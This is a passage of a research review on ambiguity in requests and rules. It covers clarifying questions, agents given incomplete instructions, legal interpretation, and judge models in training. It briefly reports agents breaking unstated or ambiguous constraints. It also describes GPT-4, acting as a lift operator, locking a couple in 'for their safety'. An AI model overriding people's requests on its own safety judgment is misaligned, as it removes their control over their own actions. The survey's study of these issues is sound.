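| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Responses with an error accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and read the responses faster. The questions mainly made them readier to accept responses, whether right or wrong, and their ability to tell good responses from bad ones seems to have stayed about the same. Their d′ was about 0.6 without questions and 0.7 with them, counting acceptance of a correct response as a hit and of a faulty one as a false alarm.

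Some of this was reasonable, because the assistant had used people's answers to offer options they preferred. But the questions also distracted people from mistakes on the same topics. People accepted 60% of responses with an error on a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the error was on another topic. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering questions makes people feel the assistant has understood them. It may have understood the preference it asked about and still have got a requirement wrong.

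### Agents with incomplete instructions

Guessing is riskier when a model can act. An agent is a model that uses tools, for example to edit files or run programs. It works inside a harness, the software that passes it information and carries out its commands. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses. Each of its 48 tasks had seven versions. One gave full instructions, and in the other six the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Each model attempted every version three times in each harness, for a total of 20,160 runs.

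Agents that asked a question never got a reply. Huang and colleagues instead estimated how often the agents would have finished the task without breaking a constraint if each question had led to full instructions.

| Instructions | Finished | Kept the constraints | Succeeded | Estimated success with replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
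| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

An agent that doesn't know the goal tends to get stuck, but one that doesn't know the constraints can finish the job while breaking them. The zero in the last row is a harsh score, since no agent can be expected to follow a rule that nobody mentioned. The row for ambiguous constraints shows a fairer test, in which the agents finished nearly as often as with full instructions but broke a constraint in more than half the runs.

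Replies would have helped most when the goal was missing. The estimated gain of 24 points means that agents asked in at least 24% of those runs. By a rough calculation, they asked in only about 5% of the runs with missing constraints. They also seem to have asked much less often about ambiguous goals than about missing ones. This may be because an omission is easier to find than a second meaning. It may also be because agents can carry on with an ambiguous goal but often can't start without a goal.

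The harness made a large difference to how often the models asked. The same five models asked in an average of 26.6% of the underspecified runs in a harness called NullClaw, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three, so training can't be the only reason agents don't ask.

*Ambig-SWE* (2025) tested models on coding tasks with details removed. The models had trouble telling complete instructions from incomplete ones, but interacting with a user improved their performance by up to 74%. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) points out that a test that hides a detail is easier than real work with a developer, where the agent also has to clarify ambiguity and revise its work as new instructions arrive.

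### What developers say, and how often agents ask

Developers' published guidelines tell models to ask, but leave a lot to their judgement. OpenAI's *Model Spec* of October 2025 says models should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". It also tells them to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. In the February 2025 version, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, stating assumptions and asking questions was a guideline, the most easily overridden type of rule. Context alone can override a guideline, so a model might reasonably ask less when a developer has set it up to work unattended. OpenAI updated the document in August 2026, but its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no change to the advice on asking.

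Anthropic says it trains its model Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks. In about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones (Anthropic, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). According to the software company Cosmic, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted it in 7.1%.

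These rates are much higher than those in Su and Cardie's study, but most of the stops had little to do with ambiguity. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to get test results and other diagnostic information (21%). Only 13% of its stops sought to clarify a vague or incomplete request. If that share also holds for the most complex tasks, Claude asked about unclear requests in roughly 2% of turns on those tasks. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for stopping, and cautions that some questions may have been unnecessary and that Claude may not have stopped at the right moments. The figures cover only the questions Claude asked, so they don't show how many ambiguous requests it misread without asking.

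## Disputed wording in contracts, statutes and rules for AI models

A user can often correct a misread request in the next message, but a disagreement over the wording of a contract or statute may come to light only in court, where it can decide who pays for an injury or how long someone spends in prison. Developers now write rules for language models too, and use other models to interpret those rules when training or checking the models that must follow them.

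### Was it pollution?

Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008), in *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, tested whether people know how many others share their reading of a contract. They gave a story to each of 120 people queuing at a concession stand in a park. In one story, workers at a company that sells sand for sandblasting breathe in contaminated sand and fall ill. The company has to pay damages and files an insurance claim, which depends on whether "pollution" caused the injury. The 60 people who read this story answered yes, no or "can't decide", then estimated how many of 100 volunteers would agree with them. Solan and colleagues also gave the story to 33 judges at a conference.

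| Did pollution cause it? | Laypeople who gave this answer | Laypeople they expected to agree | Judges who gave this answer | Judges they expected to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 45.0% | 60.5% | 12.1% | 69.5% |
| No | 41.7% | 63.4% | 60.6% | 68.8% |
| Can't decide | 13.3% | 38.4% | 27.3% | 77.2% |

On average, laypeople overestimated agreement by 19 points and judges by 26. This is false consensus bias, the tendency to overestimate how many others share one's own view. In a second story, laypeople were asked whether blasting that shook a house counted as "earth movement"; 40% said yes, 40% said no and 20% were undecided. Those who answered yes or no again expected more than 60% to agree with them.

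Most of the judges' error came from those whose answers had the least support. The 20 judges who answered no to the pollution question overestimated agreement with their answer by only about 8 points, while the four who answered yes and the nine who were undecided overestimated it by more.

Solan and colleagues picked these terms because courts had disagreed about them, which makes people more likely to overestimate how many others agree with them. People who always expected two thirds of others to agree with them would overestimate agreement on disputed terms and underestimate it on clear ones. But the choice of terms can't explain why laypeople who answered yes and those who answered no gave different estimates of how many others would say yes. Those who answered yes expected 60.5% of others to say yes. Those who answered no expected 63.4% to say no, which leaves at most 36.6% for yes,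 a difference of at least 23.9 points.

Some of this may be sensible. A person's own reading is evidence of how people read, and it may be the only evidence they have. The rule of succession, a textbook formula for estimating a proportion from a few cases, gives someone with one case and two possible answers an estimate of

(1 + 1) / (1 + 2) ≈ 67%

A judge who starts there should lower the estimate after learning that other judges disagree. Warnings about false consensus bias may not help much. Solan and colleagues cite an experiment by Krueger and Clement in which people still showed the bias after being told about it.

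### When a judge sees no ambiguity

If a judge decides that a contract is clear, the parties generally can't use outside evidence to contradict it. If the judge finds it ambiguous, they can use that evidence, and courts usually interpret an ambiguous insurance policy in the policyholder's favour. Suppose the sand company's policy excludes injuries caused by pollution. A judge who is sure that contaminated sand is pollution will let the insurer refuse to pay, but one who leans the same way and accepts that others could reasonably disagree may make it pay.

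Judges typically decide whether a second reading is reasonable by consulting their own sense of the language. This is a poor test because people can be confident in a reading that others don't share. Of the 60 laypeople given the pollution story, 54 were at least moderately confident in their answers, although they disagreed with one another. A confident reader has no doubts that would make them look for another reading, and can easily assume their own is the ordinary one.

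Overestimating agreement can't be the whole explanation, though. The laypeople who answered yes still expected about 40 in 100 others to disagree, which is plenty to make the wording ambiguous if ambiguity means disagreement among readers. A judge with the same expectations would also have to think those 40 people were mistaken, or never think about them, to call the policy clear.

Courts differ on whether to consider how others have read a text when deciding if it is ambiguous. In 1934 an Ohio court held that a clause is ambiguous if courts in several places have interpreted it in conflicting ways. In 1992 a federal appeals court declined to follow that approach in a case about fumes from a leaking furnace, and judged for itself that the pollution exclusion was clear. Solan and colleagues argue that disagreement between judges is better evidence of ambiguity than any one judge's confidence.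 In *Ambiguity in Law*, Garner describes cases in which three courts in turn find the same text unambiguous but give it three different meanings. Garner treats such persistent disagreement as some evidence that the text supports more than one reading.

Part of the dispute over "pollution" may be about vagueness, since contaminated sand isn't a typical example. But courts have also given the word two distinct meanings. Some limit it to traditional environmental pollution, while others apply the broad definitions in insurance policies, which cover almost any contaminant. A Kansas court used a broad definition to find that metal fragments in cattle feed were unambiguously pollution.

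### Asking about other readers

If people can estimate disagreement but don't think to do so, asking them a different question might help. Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani tested this in their 2010 survey of law students. One of their cases, which Litigation and Trial reproduces, concerned a minimum five-year sentence for distributing more than one gram of a "mixture or substance" containing LSD. The defendant's LSD weighed 50 milligrams, or five grams with the blotter paper it was on. The law didn't specify whether to count the paper.

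When the researchers asked students whether a statute was ambiguous, those who strongly preferred one outcome were much less likely to say that it was. The answers no longer showed this bias when the researchers asked whether ordinary readers would agree about the meaning. The researchers suggest that the word "ambiguous" leads people to consult how sure they feel, which wanting an outcome increases, while a question about other readers draws their attention away from that feeling.

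The federal judge Frank Easterbrook was surprised that so many students found the LSD law clear. Every judge on his court and every Supreme Court justice had found it ambiguous and disagreed only about what to do next. The judges had also seen the rest of the statute, which the students hadn't. Students may therefore miss ambiguities that experienced judges notice, whatever outcome they prefer.

In *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation*, Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2011) asked more than 1,500 law students what disputed statutes meant. The students reported which side they wanted to win, and the researchers told them to set that preference aside when interpreting the text. One case was about whether "knowingly", in a law against shipping sexually explicit videos of minors, applied to the performer's age. The seller knew the video was sexually explicit but claimed not to know that the performer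 was under 18.

Among students who strongly wanted the government to win, 85% thought its reading fitted the text better, compared with 11% of those who strongly wanted the defendant to win. Other students instead judged which reading ordinary readers would think fitted better. The gap between the two camps then disappeared, with 37% and 40% choosing the government's reading.

The effect was smaller in other cases. The table, calculated from the researchers' statistical model, shows how many points students' interpretations moved towards the government for each point their preferences did. Both used four-point scales, so 0 means preferences made no difference and 1 means interpretations moved as far as preferences did.

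| Case | Which reading fits the text? | Which fits the drafters' intent? | Which would ordinary readers choose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is offering a gun in exchange for drugs a "use" of it? | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| Did the seller have to know the performer's age? | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Did someone who lied on a form have to know it would go to the government? | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Does "attorney's fee" include fees for experts? | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
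| All four cases | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.21 |

Asking about the drafters hardly helped, so thinking about somebody else is evidently not enough. Students also tended to predict that courts would rule the way the students themselves wanted. Farnsworth and colleagues speculate that people assume legislators and judges are sensible and therefore share their views, but think of ordinary readers as a little duller than themselves.

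We can't tell whether the students' predictions were right, because nobody asked a sample of ordinary readers. Solan and colleagues' participants also estimated how other people would understand a word, and their estimates leaned towards their own readings. Those readings had little to do with who would benefit. When answering yes meant that the insurer had to pay, 14 of 30 laypeople said yes, and when it meant that the insurer didn't, 13 of 30 did. Asking people about ordinary readers may therefore reduce the influence of what they want without correcting their assumption that others understand a word as they do. A survey would avoid both problems but would take time and money.

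### Asking a model for the ordinary meaning

Some judges have consulted language models about the meaning of disputed words. In a dispute over whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered installing an in-ground trampoline, Judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of the word. He reasoned that models learn from so much everyday writing that they can usefully predict how ordinary people use words.

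Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested this idea on 138 insurance scenarios, each of which about 30 people had judged in an earlier study. They asked 15 models, mostly small open ones, nine versions of the same question about each scenario. Some versions reversed "yes or no" or listed lettered options, and others added a negation, as in "do you agree with the following statement: John is not covered". The model reached the same conclusion under all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario.

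That figure is weaker evidence that the models interpret policies badly than it appears. A model that ignored the policy and always answered "yes", or "A" when the options have letters, would find the claimant covered under five wordings and not covered under four. The smallest instruction-tuned Llama model split five to four on 129 of the 138 scenarios and answered "covered" to every scenario under the simplest wording, so it was probably repeating the same answer regardless of the policy.

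GPT-4 did much better. For 125 scenarios, it reached the same conclusion under at least seven of the nine wordings, but it did so under all nine for only five scenarios. Some of its answers may have changed because it had trouble with negation rather than with the policy. A question that combines "Do you disagree" with "is not covered" is hard for people too, and nobody tested people on all nine wordings. The inconsistency still matters in court, where a lawyer could try different wordings until a model gave the answer that suited the client.

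GPT-4 also came closest to the human judgements. Under the simplest wording, its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people considered a claimant covered. With a cut-off chosen to fit the human answers, they predicted the majority's view in 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always predicting "covered". Some of its errors were large. In one scenario, an artist fills an upstairs bath with paint for dipping sculptures, the bath cracks, and the paint damages the walls. The policy covers a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people considered the artist covered, perhaps because paint isn't water.

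Martínez compared courts' claims about plain meaning with the judgements of ordinary and expert readers, and tested GPT-4. According to Purushothama and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of Martínez's items, and on 83% of those with a clear majority. Martínez concluded that models can track the consensus at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues think judges should hesitate to rely on a tool that is wrong about a fifth of the time and doesn't reliably indicate when. Both positions are reasonable, because Martínez compares the model with courts, while Purushothama and colleagues compare it with what a judge would need to trust it.

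Neither figure measures whether a model recognises that readers disagree. If people split 52 to 48 over a clause, a model that picks the more popular answer gets full marks even if it treats the clause as clear. Waldon and colleagues, who wrote the 138 scenarios, had tested this more directly with InstructGPT, now a very old model. It predicted more agreement among people than there was, although giving it examples reduced the error. Petersen and colleagues found that GPT-5, when it reasoned before answering, gave fairly stable answers when the question was reworded but still didn't match human judgements well. Someone who checked GPT-5 by rephrasing the question could easily mistake its consistent answers for the public's view.

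### Unstable answers and "hard to say"

Purushothama and colleagues made the models choose between covered and not covered, while the people could also answer "can't decide". Recent models often use such an option when given one. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), Zheng, Lee and colleagues gave ten models 220 opinions by US Supreme Court justices. For each opinion, the models answered 14 questions about the justice's approach to law, such as whether the justice put a law's text or its purpose first. The models could pick a side or answer "Unknown/Hard to Say". Three people with legal training answered the same questions.

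For seven of the ten models, the most common mismatch was answering "hard to say" where an annotator had picked a side. The other three, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, more often picked the opposite side. The models' instructions had discouraged "hard to say" except for opinions where the evidence was missing, evenly balanced or too weak to support either side.

The questions were about judges' philosophies, so the study doesn't show how models respond to ambiguous wording. Some of the models' "hard to say" answers were also justified. Every model gave that answer more often when the annotators disagreed, and the scoring penalised this. Suppose one annotator answers "text", another "purpose" and the third "hard to say". A model that answers "hard to say" summarises their answers fairly, but the scoring counts it as too uncertain twice, once for each annotator who gave a definite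 answer.

Instability and excessive caution sound like opposite faults, but they can have the same cause. Suppose that reading a policy gives a model a leaning *e*, which is positive for "covered" and negative for "not covered", and that the wording of the question adds a push *w*. A model that has to choose answers "covered" when

*e* + *w* > 0

A model that may also answer "hard to say" does so when the total is too close to zero:

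|*e* + *w*| < *t*

Suppose the leaning is 0.1, and one wording adds 0.3 towards "covered" while another subtracts 0.3. The totals are 0.4 and −0.2, so a model that has to choose answers the two wordings differently. If the model can also answer "hard to say" and *t* is 0.5, it gives that answer both times. With a leaning of 0.9, the totals would be 1.2 and 0.6, and the model would answer "covered" for both wordings, with or without the "hard to say" option.

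In this sketch, a high threshold can also make a model decline to choose even when it has a definite reading, and a low one can make it answer without showing that its leaning is very weak. Instructions can change the threshold a lot, as they did when GPT-4o judged unclear pronouns. No experiment has tested whether the same models show both faults, since Purushothama and colleagues used mostly small, older models and Zheng and colleagues used recent ones.

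An answer of "hard to say" is weak evidence that a model has noticed an ambiguity. The model may show little leaning because it found two equally good readings, or because it couldn't make sense of the clause. Asking it to state the readings would help tell these cases apart.

### How a rule's meaning enters training

In the legal examples, a model's reading becomes one opinion that a judge can ignore. When a model interprets the rules for training another model, its reading can affect every later conversation. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, trains models using a list of written principles. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, identify two steps in which a model has to interpret them:

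1. A model writes a response, and a copy of the model criticises it using a randomly chosen principle. The first model then revises the response, and a new model learns from the revisions.
2. The new model writes pairs of responses, and a judge model decides which of the two better follows a principle. Further training makes the preferred kind of response more likely.

Neither step checks whether another reader would have understood the principle differently. Courts have precedents, and higher courts can correct a lower court's interpretation, but He and colleagues find no comparable safeguards in this kind of training.

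They illustrate the problem with a conversation in which GPT-4 operated a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction. A passenger had told the model that the city was locked down because of a deadly virus. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, the model locked them in the lift to keep them safe. It later let them out under the same rule, on the grounds that keeping them there might do more harm.

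### One rule, two verdicts

He and colleagues also give the example of a rule to "minimize harm". A model could take harm to mean only physical harm, or also harm to people's feelings and reputations. Suppose a user asks for help with an honest review of a wedding photographer who lost all the pictures. Response A names the photographer and describes what happened. Response B is so gentle that nobody would learn that the pictures were lost. A judge model has to decide whether A follows the rule and which response is better.

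| | Only physical harm counts | Feelings and reputations count too |
|---|---|---|
| Harm done by response A | None | Damages the photographer's reputation |
| Harm done by response B | None | Little or none |
| Does A minimize harm? | Yes | No, because B does less |
| Preferred response | A, because it is more useful | B |

Each verdict follows correctly from one reading of the rule, but only the verdict goes into the training. Developers often train a reward model, which scores responses, to match such preferences. If the judge prefers A in a share *q* of comparisons, a common type of reward model learns scores that satisfy

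score(A) − score(B) = ln(*q* / (1 − *q*))

If the judge switches unpredictably between the two readings and prefers A half the time, both responses score the same and training favours neither. If it prefers A 70% of the time, A scores about 0.85 higher. If it reads harm broadly 99 times out of 100, B scores about 4.6 higher, and the trained model will learn to write very gentle reviews.

The last case may be the hardest for a developer to detect, because consistent verdicts, unlike erratic ones, look like good data. A developer who had only physical harm in mind would end up with a model that avoids frank criticism, and would see no sign in the judge's verdicts that the rule had two meanings.

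### How far models disagree about the same rules

Using several judge models can expose some of these differences. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values. In one, a user asks for a paragraph for a board meeting that presents a 50% saving from cloud computing as guaranteed, without caveats. The researchers then gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro OpenAI's full *Model Spec* and asked whether responses by five OpenAI models complied with it.

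Each pair of judges gave the same verdict about 70% of the time. Corrected for chance, the three judges' agreement was 0.42. These figures imply that they would have agreed about 48% of the time by chance. Zhang and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to different interpretations of the principles and their wording.

The measured rate of rule-breaking depended heavily on how the researchers combined the judges' verdicts. Among the requests on which the OpenAI models' responses differed most, all five models broke the rules for 9.7% of them by majority vote, and for 49.4% if an objection from any one judge was enough. A majority vote gives a developer a single answer for each response, but it hides the two-to-one splits that could reveal an ambiguous rule.

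These rates would probably be lower for everyday requests, since the researchers designed theirs to be difficult. Some failures also involve no ambiguity, because two clear principles can conflict however they are interpreted. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that both ambiguity and conflict leave annotators and training algorithms to determine which responses should rank higher.

Judges can also agree on what a rule means but differ in how strictly they apply it. *BMMS* (2026) reports how often GPT-4o broke the firm rules in its own specification, according to three judge models. On the same 40 test requests, the rate was 22.5% with a judge from Google, 35.0% with the main judge and 42.5% with a judge from OpenAI. Dropping a qualifier such as "unless" can change a rule's meaning, and some of the rules had apparently lost a qualifier, which would make all three rates too high even if the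 judges had applied the rules in the same way.

The judges nevertheless ranked the tested models in the same order, except for one pair that swapped places. This suggests that the judges differed mainly in strictness. *SpecEval* (2025) found a similar pattern with earlier judges. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most lenient and GPT-4.1 the strictest, and both gave slightly higher scores to their own outputs.

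A stable ranking helps someone who wants to know which model follows its rules best, but it is less useful for training, where each verdict matters. The rates of 22.5% and 42.5% correspond to 9 and 17 violations in 40 requests, so the two judges disagreed about at least 8 requests. Adjusting one judge's strictness could equalise the totals without making the two agree on which responses broke the rules.

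### Making the rules clearer

He et al. tested two remedies borrowed from law on 5,000 scenarios taken from real conversations with chatbots. They revised rules that a panel of models had interpreted differently, as a legislature amends an unclear statute. They also gave the models instructions for interpreting rules, like the principles that guide judges. Both remedies significantly improved the consistency of the models' judgements.

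Greater consistency is useful, but the models could become consistent by all adopting a meaning that the rule's author didn't intend. Rewriting "minimize harm" as "minimize physical harm" should lead most judges to accept the frank review of the photographer, while adding "including harm to reputations" should lead most to reject it. Either change would make the verdicts more consistent, so the developer can't use consistency to choose between them.

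Lawmakers sometimes leave wording broad on purpose, because it helps them reach agreement and lets a law adapt to situations they can't foresee. A developer may want the same flexibility, since no list of harms will be complete. He et al. argue that broad wording is riskier in AI training because there are no institutions like courts to correct a bad interpretation. A developer can reduce the risk by publishing worked examples with the rule. A single example about a harsh but truthful review would settle whether "harm" includes damage to a reputation, while leaving the rest of the rule broad.

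## How model judges score requests that people read differently

A model judge is a language model that scores or compares models' outputs. It has to interpret each user's request as well as the rules for grading the reply. One real request was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One reply introduced itself as a server and described how robust it was. Another printed a server's command prompt and waited for a command. The user may have wanted a speech in character or a simulation to type into. A judge that allows for only one reading will mark down the reply that fits the other, and the score won't show that this was the reason.

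### From a request to a score

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared several versions of the usual procedure. For a single reply, it works roughly like this:

1. The judge receives the request, the reply and instructions to rate the reply from 1 to 9 for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy.
2. In some versions, it first writes a short explanation.
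3. It assigns a probability to each possible score.
4. A program keeps either the most probable score or the average score, weighted by the probabilities.

The judge may never think of a second reading. If it does, its explanation may still settle on one reading, and the scores will follow from that. The last step can remove whatever doubt is left. Suppose a judge would give the command prompt a 9 on one reading and a 1 on the other, and considers the readings equally likely. The average is

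0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5

Suppose a reply deserves a 9 on one reading of a request and a 1 on another. If a model judge gives the two scores nearly equal probability and the program averages them by probability, the reply gets about a 5, the same score as a dull reply that deserves a 5 on any reading. If the program keeps only the most probable score, a tiny difference in probability decides whether the reply gets a 9 or a 1.

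Judges' scores rarely have two peaks like this. Wang and colleagues calculated how much probability they would have to add to a judge's score distribution to leave a single peak, as a share of the new total. The share would be 78% in the example above. For GPT-4o, it averaged about 1% when the model gave no explanation and almost zero when it gave one. Asking for an explanation also narrowed the typical spread of its scores from about 10% of the scale to 4%. The researchers suggest that writing an explanation commits a judge to one line of reasoning. They didn't choose the requests for their ambiguity, so a single peak may often have been appropriate.

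Developers commonly keep only the majority's choice for each pair of replies, which can remove a second reading of the request from the data before the reward model is trained. If three out of four people prefer the command prompt, the training data record only that it is better. Keeping all four votes would preserve the split, but a single score per reply still can't distinguish two replies that everyone likes equally from two that different people strongly prefer.

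Grading instructions can also rule out a second reading. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) used a model judge with different instructions for different types of question. For questions with a single answer, the judge had to mark a reply as incorrect if it offered several candidates and not all of them were right. That rule makes sense when a question has only one answer, but if it were applied to "Who played Annie?" with one actress in the answer key, a reply that named the actress in each version would be marked incorrect.

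The judge's instructions labeled each ambiguous question as ambiguous. Its verdicts then matched a human annotator's on all 50 replies sampled from each model. So a judge can grade replies to ambiguous questions well, at least when someone else has already found the ambiguity.

Like the principles used in training, the grading criteria may themselves have several meanings. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) cites OpenAI's instructions for detecting political bias, which rely on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage". People from different political traditions understand these terms differently, but a model judge still has to produce a bias score.

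### What people disagree about

We need to know what people disagree about before treating their disagreement as a sign of ambiguity. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which people compared pairs of replies. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs, with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000, with three to five each. Annotators disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

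The researchers then went through samples of these pairs by hand and sorted the causes into ten categories. The table shows the most common ones. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a pair could have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The replies address different valid interpretations of the request | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
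| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| Different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |

Only the first row is clearly about meaning. Two people can understand a request for a recipe the same way and still disagree about whether the recipe should have headings. Even the first row mixes ambiguous requests with requests that leave out a detail.

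Multiplying the shares suggests that people disagreed partly because they interpreted the request differently in about 8% of all MultiPref pairs and 5% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. These are rough estimates from small samples, and the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes of disagreement (0.59 and 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance). Still, the percentages amount to several hundred pairs in each dataset. If developers keep only the majority's choice, a reward model learns to treat one interpretation of each of these requests as correct.

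### A winner where people disagree

Zhang and colleagues then gave a model judge the same pairs, using a standard prompt for comparing two replies. The table shows how often it picked a winner instead of declaring a tie.

| Annotators' opinions | Winner picked, MultiPref | Winner picked, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
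| They disagreed | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| They disagreed, with strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge declared more ties when most people had no preference. When people had strong and opposite preferences, it picked a winner about as often as when they agreed. It could apparently detect when two replies were similar in quality, but not when people would disagree about which was better.

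Only about a fifth of the disagreements involved different interpretations, and the table combines them with the rest, so these figures don't show how well judges detect ambiguity. Picking a winner when annotators disagree isn't always a mistake, either. If three quarters of users prefer short replies, a judge that favours the shorter one correctly predicts what most of them want. Misreading a request is different, because the person who wrote it usually had one meaning in mind. If a user wanted a command prompt from the PostgreSQL server, a speech is the wrong reply even if three annotators wanted one.

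Reward models were no better at detecting disagreement. The researchers tested whether these models gave the two replies in a pair closer scores when people strongly disagreed about which was better. They measured how often a randomly chosen divisive pair had a smaller score gap than a randomly chosen pair on which people agreed. Guessing would give 50%. The results were between 40% and 49% for two large existing reward models and several that the researchers trained from Llama 3 8B. Training on every vote instead of the majority's choice made little difference.

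They did somewhat better with a reward model that predicts both an average score μ for each reply and how much people's scores will vary, σ. It treats a pair of replies, A and B, as divisive when

|μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>| − λ(σ<sub>A</sub> + σ<sub>B</sub>)

is small, where λ sets how much weight the variation gets. This raised the measure to 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and the model was as good as ordinary ones at predicting which reply people preferred. Another version, which predicts how many people would give each score from 1 to 5, reached 65% on HelpSteer2. A developer could use such a model to find pairs worth a closer look, but someone would still have to work out whether people had understood the request differently or just disliked long replies.

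### Covering both readings or asking

A model that has noticed two readings of a request can answer both or ask which one the user meant. Zhang and colleagues tested which of these a judge prefers, using underspecified requests from the CocoNot dataset. GPT-4o sorted the replies into those that gave several answers and those that asked for clarification, and a judge scored each reply separately. Replies with several answers averaged 8.48 out of 10, and clarifying questions averaged 6.94.

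They found the same tendency in WildBench, a test that uses a model judge to score replies to real users' requests. Of the 50 requests their reward model rated most divisive, eight were underspecified. In six of those eight, one model asked for clarification, and its reply lost in five. Six cases are too few to prove much on their own.

The gap of about a point and a half may partly reflect length or quality, because the researchers don't report matching the two kinds of reply on either. The judge also saw only a single turn, which puts clarifying questions at a disadvantage because they help only after the user responds, while a list of answers helps immediately. The same disadvantage arises when people rate single turns. People who considered whole exchanges more often preferred a question to a list of answers.

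The judge's preference for lists over questions is sometimes sensible. Someone who asks who played Annie can read three names faster than they can answer a question. But a model can't cover both readings of an instruction to delete some files, because it has to either delete them or leave them. If a developer trains a model on scores like these, it will learn to prefer lists even when a list is no use. This makes it more plausible that training discourages models from asking, though the experiment didn't train a model on the scores.

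### Two raters and one date

Developers usually check a judge by comparing its ratings with people's, and people normally have to choose one rating for each item (forced choice). Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that this comparison is unreliable when more than one rating is reasonable. They recommend asking each person for a response set instead, meaning every rating that person finds reasonable.

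Suppose that on Sunday 1 March a user asks a model to email colleagues that a report is due "next Friday". The model writes that it is due on 6 March. Two raters, Ana and Ben, have to answer yes or no to the question "Does the email give the right date?"

| What the raters notice | Ana's response set | Ben's response set | Forced answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both notice both Fridays | Yes and no | Yes and no | Any combination |
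| Ana thinks only of 6 March, Ben only of 13 March | Yes | No | Ana yes, Ben no |
| Both think only of 6 March | Yes | Yes | Both yes |

If Ana says yes and Ben says no, they may have understood the request differently, or both may have noticed the ambiguity and guessed differently. If both say yes, they may both have noticed the ambiguity or both missed it. Response sets distinguish raters who understood the request differently, raters who both noticed the ambiguity, and raters who both missed it. But they can't reveal a reading that neither rater thought of, so if both missed the ambiguity, the email would still look clearly correct.

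Now suppose Ana and Ben both notice that "Friday" could mean two different dates, and both say no when in doubt. They rate ten emails. Four give the date as 6 March, and six give it as Thursday 5 March, which is wrong on either reading. A developer is choosing between two model judges.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Four emails that say 6 March | No to all four | Yes to all four |
| Six emails that say 5 March | No to four, yes to two | No to all six |
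| Matches the raters' forced answers | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Gives an answer in the raters' response sets | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The developer would choose Judge 1 when using forced answers, because it happens to share the raters' habit of saying no when in doubt, even though it approved two emails with an impossible date. Using response sets would lead the developer to choose Judge 2, which made no clear mistakes.

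Guerdan and colleagues found that this kind of reversal can matter in practice. Across 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges chosen by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. In an earlier version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), five models rated whether comments were toxic. The researchers measured, among other things, how often a judge would make the same decision as people about which outputs to block.

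The earlier version also explains mathematically why forced answers are hard to interpret. For a given item, let θ be the share of raters who would give each response set after careful thought. **E** describes how often raters overlook an option or wrongly include one, and **F** describes how they choose when several options seem reasonable. The forced answers are then

*O* = **F**(**E**θ)

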